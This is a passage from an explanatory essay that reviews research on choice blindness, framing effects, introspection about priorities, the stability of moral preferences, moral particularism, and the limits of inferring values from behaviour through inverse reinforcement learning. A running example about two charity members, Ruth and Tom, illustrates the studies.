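| First experiment, minutes later | 73% | 10% | 11% |
| First experiment, a week later | 41% | 10% | 12% |
| Second experiment, minutes later | 67% | 6% | 13% |
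| Second experiment, a week later | 47% | 8% | 17% |

These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect of the swap. People who accepted swaps had been less confident of their original answers, so some of them might have crossed the midpoint anyway. The tablet swapped answers at random, so it is fairer to compare all the swapped answers, including those that people corrected, with the answers it left alone. On that comparison, swapping an answer moved the person's opinion by about 12 or 13 points out of 100 within minutes. A week later, a modest difference remained, about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

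Among people who accepted a swap, those who had to give reasons for the answer moved about 10 points further than those who only had to confirm it. How long they talked made no difference. This fits Cushman's suggestion that people adjust their real beliefs to match their rationalisations, since reasons that played no part in the first answer helped to cause the next one. Suppose the charity's minutes wrongly record that Ruth preferred the legal office, and Tom asks her to explain. She may correct the minutes. If she doesn't, she may partly talk herself into preferring the legal office, and an accurate record of her later view would then reflect the clerk's mistake.

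Larger commitments seem harder to change. Hall's group had reported that swapped answers shifted people's voting intentions before a Swedish election. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried the same thing just before the second round of Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In Buenos Aires, three trained magicians posed as political researchers and secretly switched the questionnaires of 56 people, who accepted 60 per cent of the reversed answers. The magicians then added up the answers and told each person that their answers favoured the candidate they had meant to vote against. None of those who had named a candidate changed their mind. Some said they could never vote for the other side, and others said the questions had missed what their politics was about.

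The online version, which 3,106 people finished, gave much the same result. Among those whose answers were swapped, 5 per cent changed their voting intention, against 3.9 per cent of a control group, a difference that could easily be chance. People missed 55 per cent of the swaps. Government supporters were more likely to catch swaps about social programmes and the distribution of wealth, and opposition voters were more likely to catch swaps about corruption. These issues were central to each side's case. So people may have settled views on the matters they care about most, even if many of their other answers could be swapped without their noticing.

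The online participants also rated their confidence in each answer shown on the screen. Their confidence averaged 74.2 out of 100 for reversed answers they accepted and 80.4 for unaltered answers of similar strength. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. But they counted a reversal as noticed only if the participant asked to change the answer, so some participants may have consciously noticed a reversal and accepted the answer anyway.

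The finding that people will accept and defend swapped answers has therefore held up, but it is less certain that they are unaware of the swap. Choice blindness is harder to interpret as evidence about values, because a mark on a scale is itself a report. If Ruth doesn't notice that someone has reversed her mark, she may have no settled view of that statement, or she may have one that she never consulted. The Argentine voters kept their choice of candidate while defending answers that pointed the other way. This is a good reason not to infer that a person values nothing in particular because she accepts a swapped answer.

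### Disgust from an unrelated source

Experimenters can also change people's surroundings instead of their answers. If moral judgements come from quick feelings, a feeling with an irrelevant cause might alter them. Disgust is the feeling researchers have tested most, and they call it incidental when it is unrelated to the act people are judging.

Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotised highly susceptible people and told them that they would feel a flash of disgust whenever they read a certain ordinary word, "take" for some and "often" for others. These people later judged wrongdoing more harshly if the story contained their word. In one story with no wrongdoing, a student representative called Dan picks discussion topics that will interest both students and professors. Some people whose word appeared in this story still condemned Dan,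 and made vague remarks about him being up to something. This seemed to be an excellent example of Haidt's theory.

Other researchers tried foul smells, dirty desks and bitter drinks, and several of them also reported harsher judgements. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 such studies, published and unpublished. On average, disgust made judgements only slightly harsher, by 0.11 standard deviations. When they corrected for the fact that studies are easier to publish if they find an effect, the average fell to −0.01. They added that common flaws in the experiments made even 0.11 an upper limit.

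The effect had looked strongest for tastes and smells, so a failure to replicate it there is stronger evidence against it. In 2011, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz reported that people who drank something bitter judged moral offences more harshly, in an experiment with 57 participants. Ghelfi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 11 laboratories with 1,137 participants and did not find the effect (*Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment*, 2020).

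The hypnosis result might still be true of highly hypnotisable people, but it can no longer support a general claim about how people judge. That removes one reason to think moral values shift with the surroundings. A bad smell in the meeting room probably won't change what Ruth and Tom want for their charity. The failed studies have no bearing on disgust at the act itself, which people may well feel when they read about the siblings. That disgust could be part of what a person values rather than an interference with it.

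### The order and wording of questions

The order in which people see moral questions affects their judgements, even if they are experts. *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two acts from the runaway-train dilemma on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad): diverting the train towards one person, and putting one person in its path, either by pushing them or by pulling a lever that opened a trapdoor.

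People rated the diversion 3.2 on average when they read about it first and 4.2 when they read about it second. Since 4 meant neither good nor bad, the order alone moved the average rating from slightly good to slightly bad. Ratings of pushing hardly changed, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. Of the people who read about diverting first, 24 per cent saw no moral difference between pushing and diverting, compared with 45 per cent of those who read about pushing first.

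Philosophers were as susceptible as everyone else, including those who claimed expertise on these cases and those who said they already had a stable opinion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also made half of the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and told them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case. They took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much. The pair had found similar order effects among philosophers in 2012, and according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later research has confirmed them.

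Few people put moral reasons into words better than philosophers, so an inability to articulate them can't explain this instability. It also differs from choice blindness, because the participants accurately reported their current judgement each time, but that judgement depended on what they had read a minute earlier. The order may have some relevance, though, because someone who has just condemned pushing may notice that diverting also kills a person, and judge it more harshly to be consistent.

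One of the 2012 findings did not hold up. In that study, 62 per cent of the philosophers who read about diverting first endorsed the general principle that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect, compared with 46 per cent of the others. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, a difference in the opposite direction that could be chance. So people's general principles may be steadier than their verdicts on cases. But the evidence is mixed, because in the 2015 survey philosophers' views on whether it is worse to harm someone face to face depended on whether they had read about the push or the trapdoor.

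The rankings were much steadier than the ratings. Only 2 per cent of participants rated diverting as worse than the alternative they read about. The order of the questions would seldom mislead Tom about which of two acts a person finds worse, though it could mislead him about whether the person sees any difference between them. It would also change the answer he got about how much worse one act is than the other.

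Wording can change people's answers more than order can. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked about disasters, including a disease that will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one in four chance of saving everybody and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Among philosophers, 32 per cent chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79 per cent chose it when they described how many would die. For the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent. The outcomes were the same in both versions, so roughly half of the philosophers must have been ready to choose differently if the wording had changed.

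This matters for utility functions, whose numbers are meant to fit the gambles a person would take. An economist who asked Ruth about lives saved could end up with a different function from one who asked about lives lost, and neither function would be obviously right. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may hear "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the two versions different choices. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this should have produced the same pattern in people's answers to their second problem. Instead, those answers moved towards the ones given by people who saw the opposite wording first. Experts on these problems should also have known that the numbers were exact, but the wording swayed them just as much.

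## Measurements of how well people know their own priorities, and how long they keep them

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of several identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little access to the mental processes behind their choices and mostly explain those choices by guessing at plausible causes. According to the encyclopaedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that these claims had gone too far.

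The stockings experiment tested whether people notice an influence they would reject, since nobody thinks stockings are better because they are on the right. Tom instead needs to know how much clinics, legal advice and scholarships each count in Ruth's choices. Psychologists call these attribute weights. A shopper could fail to notice the effect of position and still know that she cares more about durability than colour.

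### Comparing reported weights with choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people know how much weight they give each attribute of an option when choosing. Each participant made 100 choices, each between two options described in a table by nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

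The researchers then estimated the weights that best fitted each person's choices. In the standard model, a person scores an option by multiplying its value on each attribute by that attribute's weight and adding the results. Suppose size has a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality 0.20, and values run from 0 to 1. A large home with a poor kitchen (0.8 and 0.2) scores 0.64, and a medium-sized home with a perfect kitchen (0.5 and 1) scores 0.575, so this person would choose the large one. The researchers also tested simpler rules, such as using a single attribute or considering only which option was better on each attribute. The standard model fitted best for only 40 per cent of participants, although earlier studies had assumed it described everyone.

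The table shows the average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights that fitted their choices.

| Whose reports, and on what | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choosers | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Choosers who used more than one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The three heaviest attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
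| Observers who saw the choices | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |

About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, and they could get a perfect score by naming it. Excluding these people lowered the averages only slightly. The correlations also stayed fairly high for the attributes that counted most, so the result doesn't depend on people knowing what they had ignored.

The observers, a separate group, each saw all of one original participant's choices, reported the weights that person seemed to have used, and earned a bonus for accuracy. They were less accurate than the choosers, who had no such bonus. So the choosers probably weren't just inferring their priorities from their own behaviour, which is what Nisbett and Wilson would expect them to do. Morris and colleagues accept that choosers might have relied on memories or private theories about themselves instead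 of direct awareness, but this hardly matters to Tom, because if Ruth is like these participants, she can describe her priorities better than he could after watching every vote she cast.

This result surprised decision scientists. When Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 of them, they predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. The researchers found no personality measure or test that reliably predicted who would be accurate, and people who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others. Tom would therefore learn little about how well Ruth knows herself from how confident she is.

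A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that people report the ratios between their weights accurately. Suppose that three attributes have true weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and that a person reports 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The correlation is 1, because both sets of weights are evenly spaced and in the same order. But the first attribute truly counts nine times as much as the third, and only one and a half times as much in the report. A formal compromise procedure would use these ratios to decide how much of one thing to trade for another. Morris and colleagues also measured the average size of the errors, which was 0.12 or 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films, on a scale from −1 to 1. Errors of that size matter little for a person's main priority, but they could easily double or halve the weight of a minor one.

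People seem to know less about influences like the one that affected the stocking shoppers. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) gave 727 people tasks that induce 11 well-known biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. People's reports of how much each bias had affected them correlated with its actual effect at between 0.3 and 0.45. People were therefore somewhat aware of these biases, but Nisbett and Wilson's doubts about self-knowledge were more accurate for biases than for priorities.

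### Schools, emails and moral choices

People may know less about priorities they seldom act on than about what they want in homes and films. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) asked people to choose between imaginary high schools that differed in graduation rates, test scores and other attributes. In the first study, 191 people made 14 choices from sets of three schools, then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each of seven attributes. The correlation between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.52, and it ranged from 0.34 to 0.54 across four studies. Parents had the same difficulty as everyone else. In 16 to 21 per cent of decisions, the stated weights favoured a different school from the fitted ones.

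These results look much worse than those for homes, but part of the difference comes from the method. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who followed their stated weights exactly, the correlation still reached only 0.79, because weights estimated from a few choices are imprecise. They also tested each attribute separately, checking whether people who claimed to give it more weight than others did so, whereas Morris and colleagues tested whether each person's nine weights had the right pattern. If nearly everyone cares most about size and says so, people will do well on the test Morris used even if they have little idea how they differ from others. Still, 0.52 is well below 0.79, so people did not fully know their own priorities.

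Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) reported an even larger gap in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*. Fifty people who handle email at work made 750 comparisons between emails, choosing which reply they would rather have an AI system draft. The emails differed in urgency, the effort of answering, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. When participants later ranked these four features, urgency came first on average. In their choices, only effort had a reliable effect, and urgency had no overall effect. Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn users' preferences from their behavior rather than their own accounts.

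The evidence for that advice is weaker than it sounds. Urgency and effort had nearly equal average ranks, 2.06 and 2.18. Lai and colleagues turned these ranks into weights of 40 and 30 per cent, and the resulting formula predicted 57.7 per cent of choices. Weights based on behaviour predicted 61.3 per cent and equal weights predicted 58.9 per cent, so none of the formulas predicted choices well. Participants also seemed to want help with urgent emails if the request was routine but not if it was new. This pattern was not statistically reliable, but if it is real, urgency affected choices in opposite directions and the effects cancelled out in the average.

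The study is better evidence that people's accounts change with time. Participants mentioned urgency in 20 per cent of the explanations they gave straight after a choice, but in 66 per cent of their reflections at the end. People may remember urgent emails more easily, or they may prefer to say they need help with deadlines rather than that they want to avoid effort.

The wish to look good could distort reports about moral priorities even more. In five experiments with 2,191 people, *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023) compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes, including benefits to others, with the preferences their choices revealed. The reports correlated strongly with the choices and were more accurate than observers' guesses. When the researchers shifted people's social preferences, the reports changed to match. But people whose motives fell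 short of their own standards tended to misreport how much they cared about others. So Ruth's reports may be least reliable where she is disappointed in herself. If she thinks a good person would put the poorest families first but she doesn't vote that way, Tom should trust her votes over what she says about her priorities.

In a smaller test, *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population* sorted people by how they behaved in games that involved repaying another player's trust. It then asked them how they had decided, offering possible strategies such as keeping the money, splitting it equally or meeting the other player's expectations. Among the 129 people whose answers were analysed, the groups' answers differed in the way their behaviour predicted. But the analysis left out people from the first of the paper's two studies whose strategy had changed during the experiment,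 and one would expect them to have the most trouble describing it.

People seem to have useful knowledge of their moral priorities, at least when a choice involves a few known outcomes. But these experiments mostly measured how generous or fair people were with money, which is simpler than measuring how much loss of dignity they would accept in exchange for a clinic.

### Objectives that people leave out

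All these researchers gave participants a list of what might matter. Ruth and Tom had to write their own, and people forget a great deal when they do that. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked people to list their objectives for decisions that mattered to them, then showed them a longer list and asked which of its items were also relevant. In three studies, people had left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as their own, and they rated the missing objectives almost as important as the ones they had thought of. The researchers found the same pattern in a case study at a technology company.

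Recognising an objective on a list doesn't prove that it was already guiding the person's choices. Some people may tick an objective because it sounds sensible. Pat, in McHugh's example, accepted the crowd as a reason not to swim only after he had decided. A stricter test would add the objective to the table of attributes and check whether people's choices change. But even if the true share of omissions is well below half, it is too large to ignore.

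Watching choices doesn't solve this problem, because researchers can fit weights only to attributes they thought to record. In the email study, 28 per cent of participants' final reflections mentioned whether the necessary information was easy to find, which was not one of the four features the researchers varied. Similarly, Ruth's vote for scholarships over vaccination may look inconsistent only because nobody, including Ruth, has listed "keep young people in the district" among her aims. She might recognise this aim at once if Tom suggested it.

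### Asking the same question for two weeks

A priority that Ruth reports accurately today is of limited use if it has changed by next week. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again (response stability). Participants decided which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, how many people depended on them and how long they had waited. Participants answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions recurred in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make participants less likely to recognise them.

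The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but only 19 and 52 of them answered enough questions to be included. On easy questions, where almost everyone favoured the same patient, people gave their own usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. On questions that divided the participants, they gave a different answer from their usual one about 10 to 14 per cent of the time, although the paper's abstract gives 10 to 18 per cent. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer to any of the six questions.

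These percentages count departures from a person's usual answer, so they understate how often two answers would conflict. If Ruth were like the people in the second study and Tom asked her one of the divisive questions twice, her answers would differ about one time in five. According to Boerstler and colleagues, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) found a similar rate in dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Between 8 and 20 per cent of their participants reversed their answer on whether someone should make the sacrifice.

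Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. People took longer when they departed from their usual choice, about 11 to 14 seconds compared with 9 or 10. In the second study, the computer asked them to confirm each choice, and they changed their answer at that point on fewer than 2 per cent of the repeated questions. The stability of their answers depended mainly on how close the decision was. The researchers estimated each person's weights and used them to score the patients. On the divisive questions, the closer the two scores were, the more often the person's answer changed.

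The formula they used for this, known as the Bradley–Terry model, treats choices as partly random:

ln(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = A's score − B's score

If the scores are equal, the person chooses each patient half the time. A gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring patient an 88 per cent chance of being chosen, and a gap of 4.6 gives a 99 per cent chance. At a gap of 2, a person's answer could therefore differ from their usual one 12 per cent of the time without any change in their priorities.

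To find out whether priorities changed as well, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with about 88 per cent for a simulated person who always followed a fixed rule. The researchers take the difference as evidence that real people changed how they decided. But real people waver on close calls even if their priorities are fixed, and the simulated person did not, so wavering might explain some of the difference.

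Models of two different people agreed on 73 to 75 per cent of pairs, hardly less often than people agreed with themselves. The comparison is misleading, partly because the models of different people drew on all their sessions and should therefore have contained less random error. Strangers will also agree about many randomly chosen pairs because nearly everyone thinks that gaining more years of life counts in a patient's favour.

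### Telling noise from a change of mind

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by much of the same team, gives better evidence of change. It analysed 404 people who had answered kidney questions in three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Depending on the question, people changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average. The researchers again fitted a model to each session, and found that two models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Noise alone would not produce this decline, because it should reduce agreement as much after two days as after eight. The correlation between agreement and the time separating sessions was only −0.12, though, so priorities seem to have shifted slowly for most people.

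Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the midpoint on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their fitted models. The 147 people who were more stable on both relied increasingly on their most important feature as the sessions went on. Another 55 often changed their answers, but their models were fairly stable and used many features. The 153 who were less stable on both kept changing how much weight they gave each feature, and models trained on their own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than models for the group that was more stable on both.

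We can't tell from choices alone whether to respect any of these changes. Someone who comes to rely on one feature may have worked out what matters most, or may be tired of reading tables. If Ruth has thought hard about clinics and changed her mind, Tom should use her new view, but if she was tired at the second meeting, he should probably use the old one. Keswani and colleagues therefore want researchers to ask people for their reasons as well. The choice blindness experiments suggest that those reasons may be rationalisations, but people can often say whether they were tired or had learned something new.

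They also compared fitted weights with people's own accounts, but only for those who had completed all five sessions. The people with the most stable answers reported their weights somewhat less accurately than the others, apparently because they named more features than they used. The difference was borderline statistically significant. If it is real, consistent answers don't indicate good self-knowledge. Someone may always choose by years of life gained yet sincerely believe that she also considers dependants and waiting time.

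The fitted weights may also be wrong. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the public about kidney decisions. Half used thresholds or other rules that simple weights don't capture. For instance, someone might ignore a patient's drinking unless it was very heavy. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six lacked confidence in their judgements or said that more information about the patients might change them. If a researcher fits a single weight for drinking to a person who uses a threshold, the weight will misdescribe her, and her accurate report of the threshold will look like a failure of self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about their own models, and suggest that people's true accuracy may be higher than the study measured.

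Asking a person more questions won't fix a model whose form doesn't match how they decide. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) simulated people whose preferences broke the usual assumptions, and tested methods that choose each question based on earlier answers, which normally saves time. When the simulated person followed a branching set of rules but the method assumed simple weights, the predictions stayed fairly inaccurate, and the chosen questions did no better than random ones. The methods also did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, when preferences changed drastically partway through and there were many features to consider. They still worked well when answers were noisy only because the options were close.

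### What Tom could ask

After Ruth has written down her aims for the charity, Tom could give her a list of possible aims taken from his own notes and from what other charities say about themselves. He could next offer her pairs of specific plans for the £200,000, ask which she prefers, and then ask how much each aim counted. If her choices and her reported weights agree, he can be fairly confident in both. If they don't, he should ask about thresholds and missing aims before deciding that she doesn't know her own priorities.

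Tom should repeat some of the questions on another day, in a different order. He needn't repeat all of them, since Boerstler and colleagues suggest that one session may be enough where people have clear preferences. Ruth will probably give the same answer to "two clinics or none?" next month, but she may change her answer to "one clinic or three legal offices?", from which Tom learns more about the rate at which she would trade one for the other. He should mostly repeat questions of the second kind, because the most informative questions tend to get the least stable answers.

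He should also ask Ruth how hard she found each choice and record that beside her answer. If she easily prefers one clinic to two legal offices, and prefers one clinic to three but finds it hard to decide, he can record that a clinic is worth more than two offices to her and perhaps about three. That range is less precise than a utility function requires, though much more precise than "health comes first". But none of the kidney studies lasted much longer than two weeks, so he would have to ask her again before relying on her answers for next year's grants.

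## Whether values can be specified without being put into words

Step 2 of the argument is that, because people make up their reasons, nobody can formally describe their own values. But the economist could ignore Ruth's reasons and fit values to her votes, as researchers did with imaginary homes and kidney patients. Philosophers and computer scientists have raised other doubts about this method, which would apply even if people never made up reasons.

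### Whether a moral outlook follows rules

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes a kind person as someone who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness. She doesn't need the word "kind", and may think of each kind act only as "the thing to do". McDowell thinks no observer could state rules that capture her values, the way one might state the grammar of a language for a fluent speaker who can't state it herself. However carefully people turned their view of how to live into rules, he argues, applying the rules mechanically would sometimes strike them as wrong, even if they hadn't changed their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces this idea to Aristotle, who held that moral generalisations are true only "for the most part".

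Part of the difficulty is that moral considerations affect one another. Kindness usually means attending to people's feelings, but sometimes it matters more to respect one person's right, even if that upsets someone else. A rule for kindness would therefore have to include a rule for fairness, and eventually rules for every other virtue. McDowell also denies that a virtuous person weighs reasons against each other. On his account, when a brave person sees that she must stay, the need to stay "silences" the danger as a reason to leave, rather than outweighing it. If Tom's concern for dignity works like this, no fixed weight will describe it, because he may stop considering the cost of helping when a family faces eviction. A formula with exceptions could allow for that, but only if someone could list the exceptions.

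McDowell asserts rather than proves that nobody could put a moral outlook fully into rules, saying this should be plain to "an unprejudiced eye". He argues mostly against the opposing view, that people can't judge consistently unless they follow a principle that someone could formulate. He borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which a man who has learned to add 2 follows the usual rule up to 1000, writing 2, 4, 6 and so on, then continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced that he is doing the same thing as before. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, people agree on how to continue because they share a sense of what is similar to what. If so, moral judgement is no worse for depending on such a sense too.

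McDowell points out that people teach a moral outlook by showing and discussing a few cases, and that the learner can then judge new ones. Tom could still learn Ruth's outlook this way, but he couldn't write down what he had learned and give it to a formal compromise procedure.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to views of this kind in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Anyone who learns a word such as "right" meets only finitely many examples, yet goes on to apply it to new acts and mostly agrees with other speakers. They argue that right acts must therefore share a pattern in their descriptive features, meaning those that can be stated without moral words. Otherwise there would be nothing for the learner to pick up, and agreement about new acts would be luck. They also point out how closely moral judgements follow descriptive facts. We might think it was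 wrong to break a promise, decide it was right when we learn that this saved a life, and return to our first judgement when we learn that it also led to many more deaths.

Perhaps only someone who already has the right interests can see the pattern. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, compare reasons for action with tin openers. Every tin opener is a physical object, but purpose is not a concept in physics, so physics gives no reason to group all possible tin openers together. People learn to recognise them because they know what it is to want a tin open. A child might similarly learn "kind" by drawing on concerns she already shares with her teachers. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could reply that those concerns must themselves respond to descriptive features, so there is a pattern after all, however untidy. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, gives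 a limited defence of the view that the acts a moral word applies to have no natural feature in common. Lopez de Sa (2008), in *Defending "Restricted Particularism" from Jackson, Pettit & Smith*, defends a more modest view, which the three had accepted their main argument did not refute.

Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, people may be unable to state a pattern that they can learn. Software can learn from examples to recognise a handwritten seven, and it stores what it has learned as a very long list of numbers. Nobody could recite the list or use it to persuade someone that an unclear digit is a one. But the list is a formal description, and a compromise procedure could use a similar one. If values are this complex, somebody might still be able to specify them even though people can't articulate them.

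The argument from learning has a more serious limit here. Millions of speakers correct one another's use of the word "right", but nobody ever taught Ruth and Tom how much dignity a clinic is worth. The argument therefore doesn't show that their answers to that question follow any pattern.

### Fitting values to conduct

Even after finding a pattern in Ruth's choices, the economist would still have to work out what she wants. Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning, which means trying to infer from an agent's behavior what rewards it is pursuing.

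Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle the matter. They describe a person by two things. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation and plays the part of a utility function. The planner is whatever turns those rewards into conduct, including all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes:

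planner(rewards) = conduct

The observer sees only the person's conduct. Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even so, for any conduct and any rewards, there is a planner that takes those rewards and produces that conduct. The proof uses a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces that conduct.

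Two of Ruth's votes are enough to show the problem. She chose a clinic over a legal office, and the scholarship scheme over the vaccination drive. Suppose a former pupil gave a moving speech just before the second vote. Every row of the table fits both votes.

| Reading | Clinic | Legal office | Scholarships | Vaccination | How Ruth decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Picks what she values more |
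| Reversed | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Picks what she values less |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Votes for the clinic and the scholarships whatever she values |
| Health first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Picks what she values more, unless a speech sways her |

As they stand, these readings could predict different votes. But the proof covers all of Ruth's conduct, so one could extend each reading to match every vote she would ever cast. Tom could then predict her votes without choosing between the readings. But to give her what she values, he would have to choose, because the straightforward reading favours clinics, the reversed one favours legal offices, and on the indifferent one it makes no difference what she gets.

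Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor, does not rule out the odd readings. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a person's values and method of choosing together. A programmer can turn the straightforward reading into the reversed one by adding two minus signs, one to the values and one to the method, so the two readings are about equally simple. The same change turns the health-first reading into one in which Ruth dislikes health care and usually picks what she values less.

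Simplicity may even count against the reading that most people would find sensible. Any combination of rewards and planner must contain enough information to produce the conduct, and the first three readings need almost nothing more. The health-first reading also needs information about which votes were mistakes and what it takes for a speech to sway her. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any reasonable account of a person contains extra information like this. Their proofs about simplicity also assume a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Designing a language in which the right answer is the shortest would require knowing the answer first.

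Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand that will lose only if Bob holds two particular cards, and Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, given his confidence, that she will probably lose. In this hand the two aims are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. We could try to tell which aim she has by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already make many assumptions when we interpret what people do in such cases.

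### Assumptions that would break the tie

Nobody thinks that Ruth dislikes clinics and keeps voting for them by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hold that observation alone can't supply them. Their result is therefore compatible with Tom knowing what Ruth wants, as long as he relies on something besides her votes.

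At a minimum, the economist could assume that Ruth usually picks what she values more when she understands the options. Anybody could supply this assumption, and it rules out the reversed and indifferent readings. It doesn't decide between the straightforward reading and the health-first one, because "usually" allows for a mistake about scholarships. The economist might also assume that Ruth's errors are random and become rarer as the gap in value between the options grows, as in the formula the kidney researchers used. But people also make the same mistake repeatedly. If a moving speech sways Ruth toward scholarships every year, the economist will mistakenly conclude that she values them highly.

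A good fit to the person's behaviour wouldn't reveal the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a standard model can find rewards to match any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen, but these may not be the person's own rewards if she doesn't decide the way the model assumes. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even the behaviour of an expert who fits the model exactly is consistent with several sets of rewards unless one adds further assumptions.

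*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that what an observer can learn about a person's values from her choices depends on what the observer assumes about how she chooses. The paper considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If the observer assumes only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can do almost as well for her as she does for herself by copying her previous choice. But no method can guarantee to find out how much better her favourite is than the alternatives. To find that out, the observer can assume that the chance of her choosing an option rises with her estimate of its value according to a known formula, and that her estimates approach the truth. The observer can then use how often she chooses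 each option to work out how far apart their values are. Tom has to know how much Ruth would lose by giving way, and he can learn this from her votes only with the help of the formula.

Psychologists could contribute a list of conditions in which people tend to choose badly. They know that the order and wording of questions affect the answers. But calling an effect a mistake requires a standard of good choice, and people disagree about that standard. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

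Ruth could also give Tom a reason to prefer the health-first reading by telling him that she regrets the scholarship vote and had let the speech sway her. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, her remark is just more conduct, which different values combined with a perverse planner could also produce, so Tom has to assume that it reflects her values. He has some reason to, since people's reported priorities matched their choices fairly well in the experiments with homes and films.

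But this makes the gap in step 2 narrower than it first looked. To infer Ruth's values from her choices, Tom has to judge which choices were mistakes. She is often the best person to ask, but her answer may be a rationalisation. She might blame the speech because she has told everyone that health comes first and doesn't like to admit she wanted the scholarships.

### What a made-up reason can still reveal

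Cushman gives Tom a reason to listen to rationalisations anyway. On this account, much of what people do comes from instinct, habit and social norms, which can guide action without people reasoning from their beliefs and desires. Evolution, experience and culture have shaped these influences, so the actions they produce are often sensible. When people invent beliefs and desires to explain such an action, they put some of that good sense into a form they can reason with.

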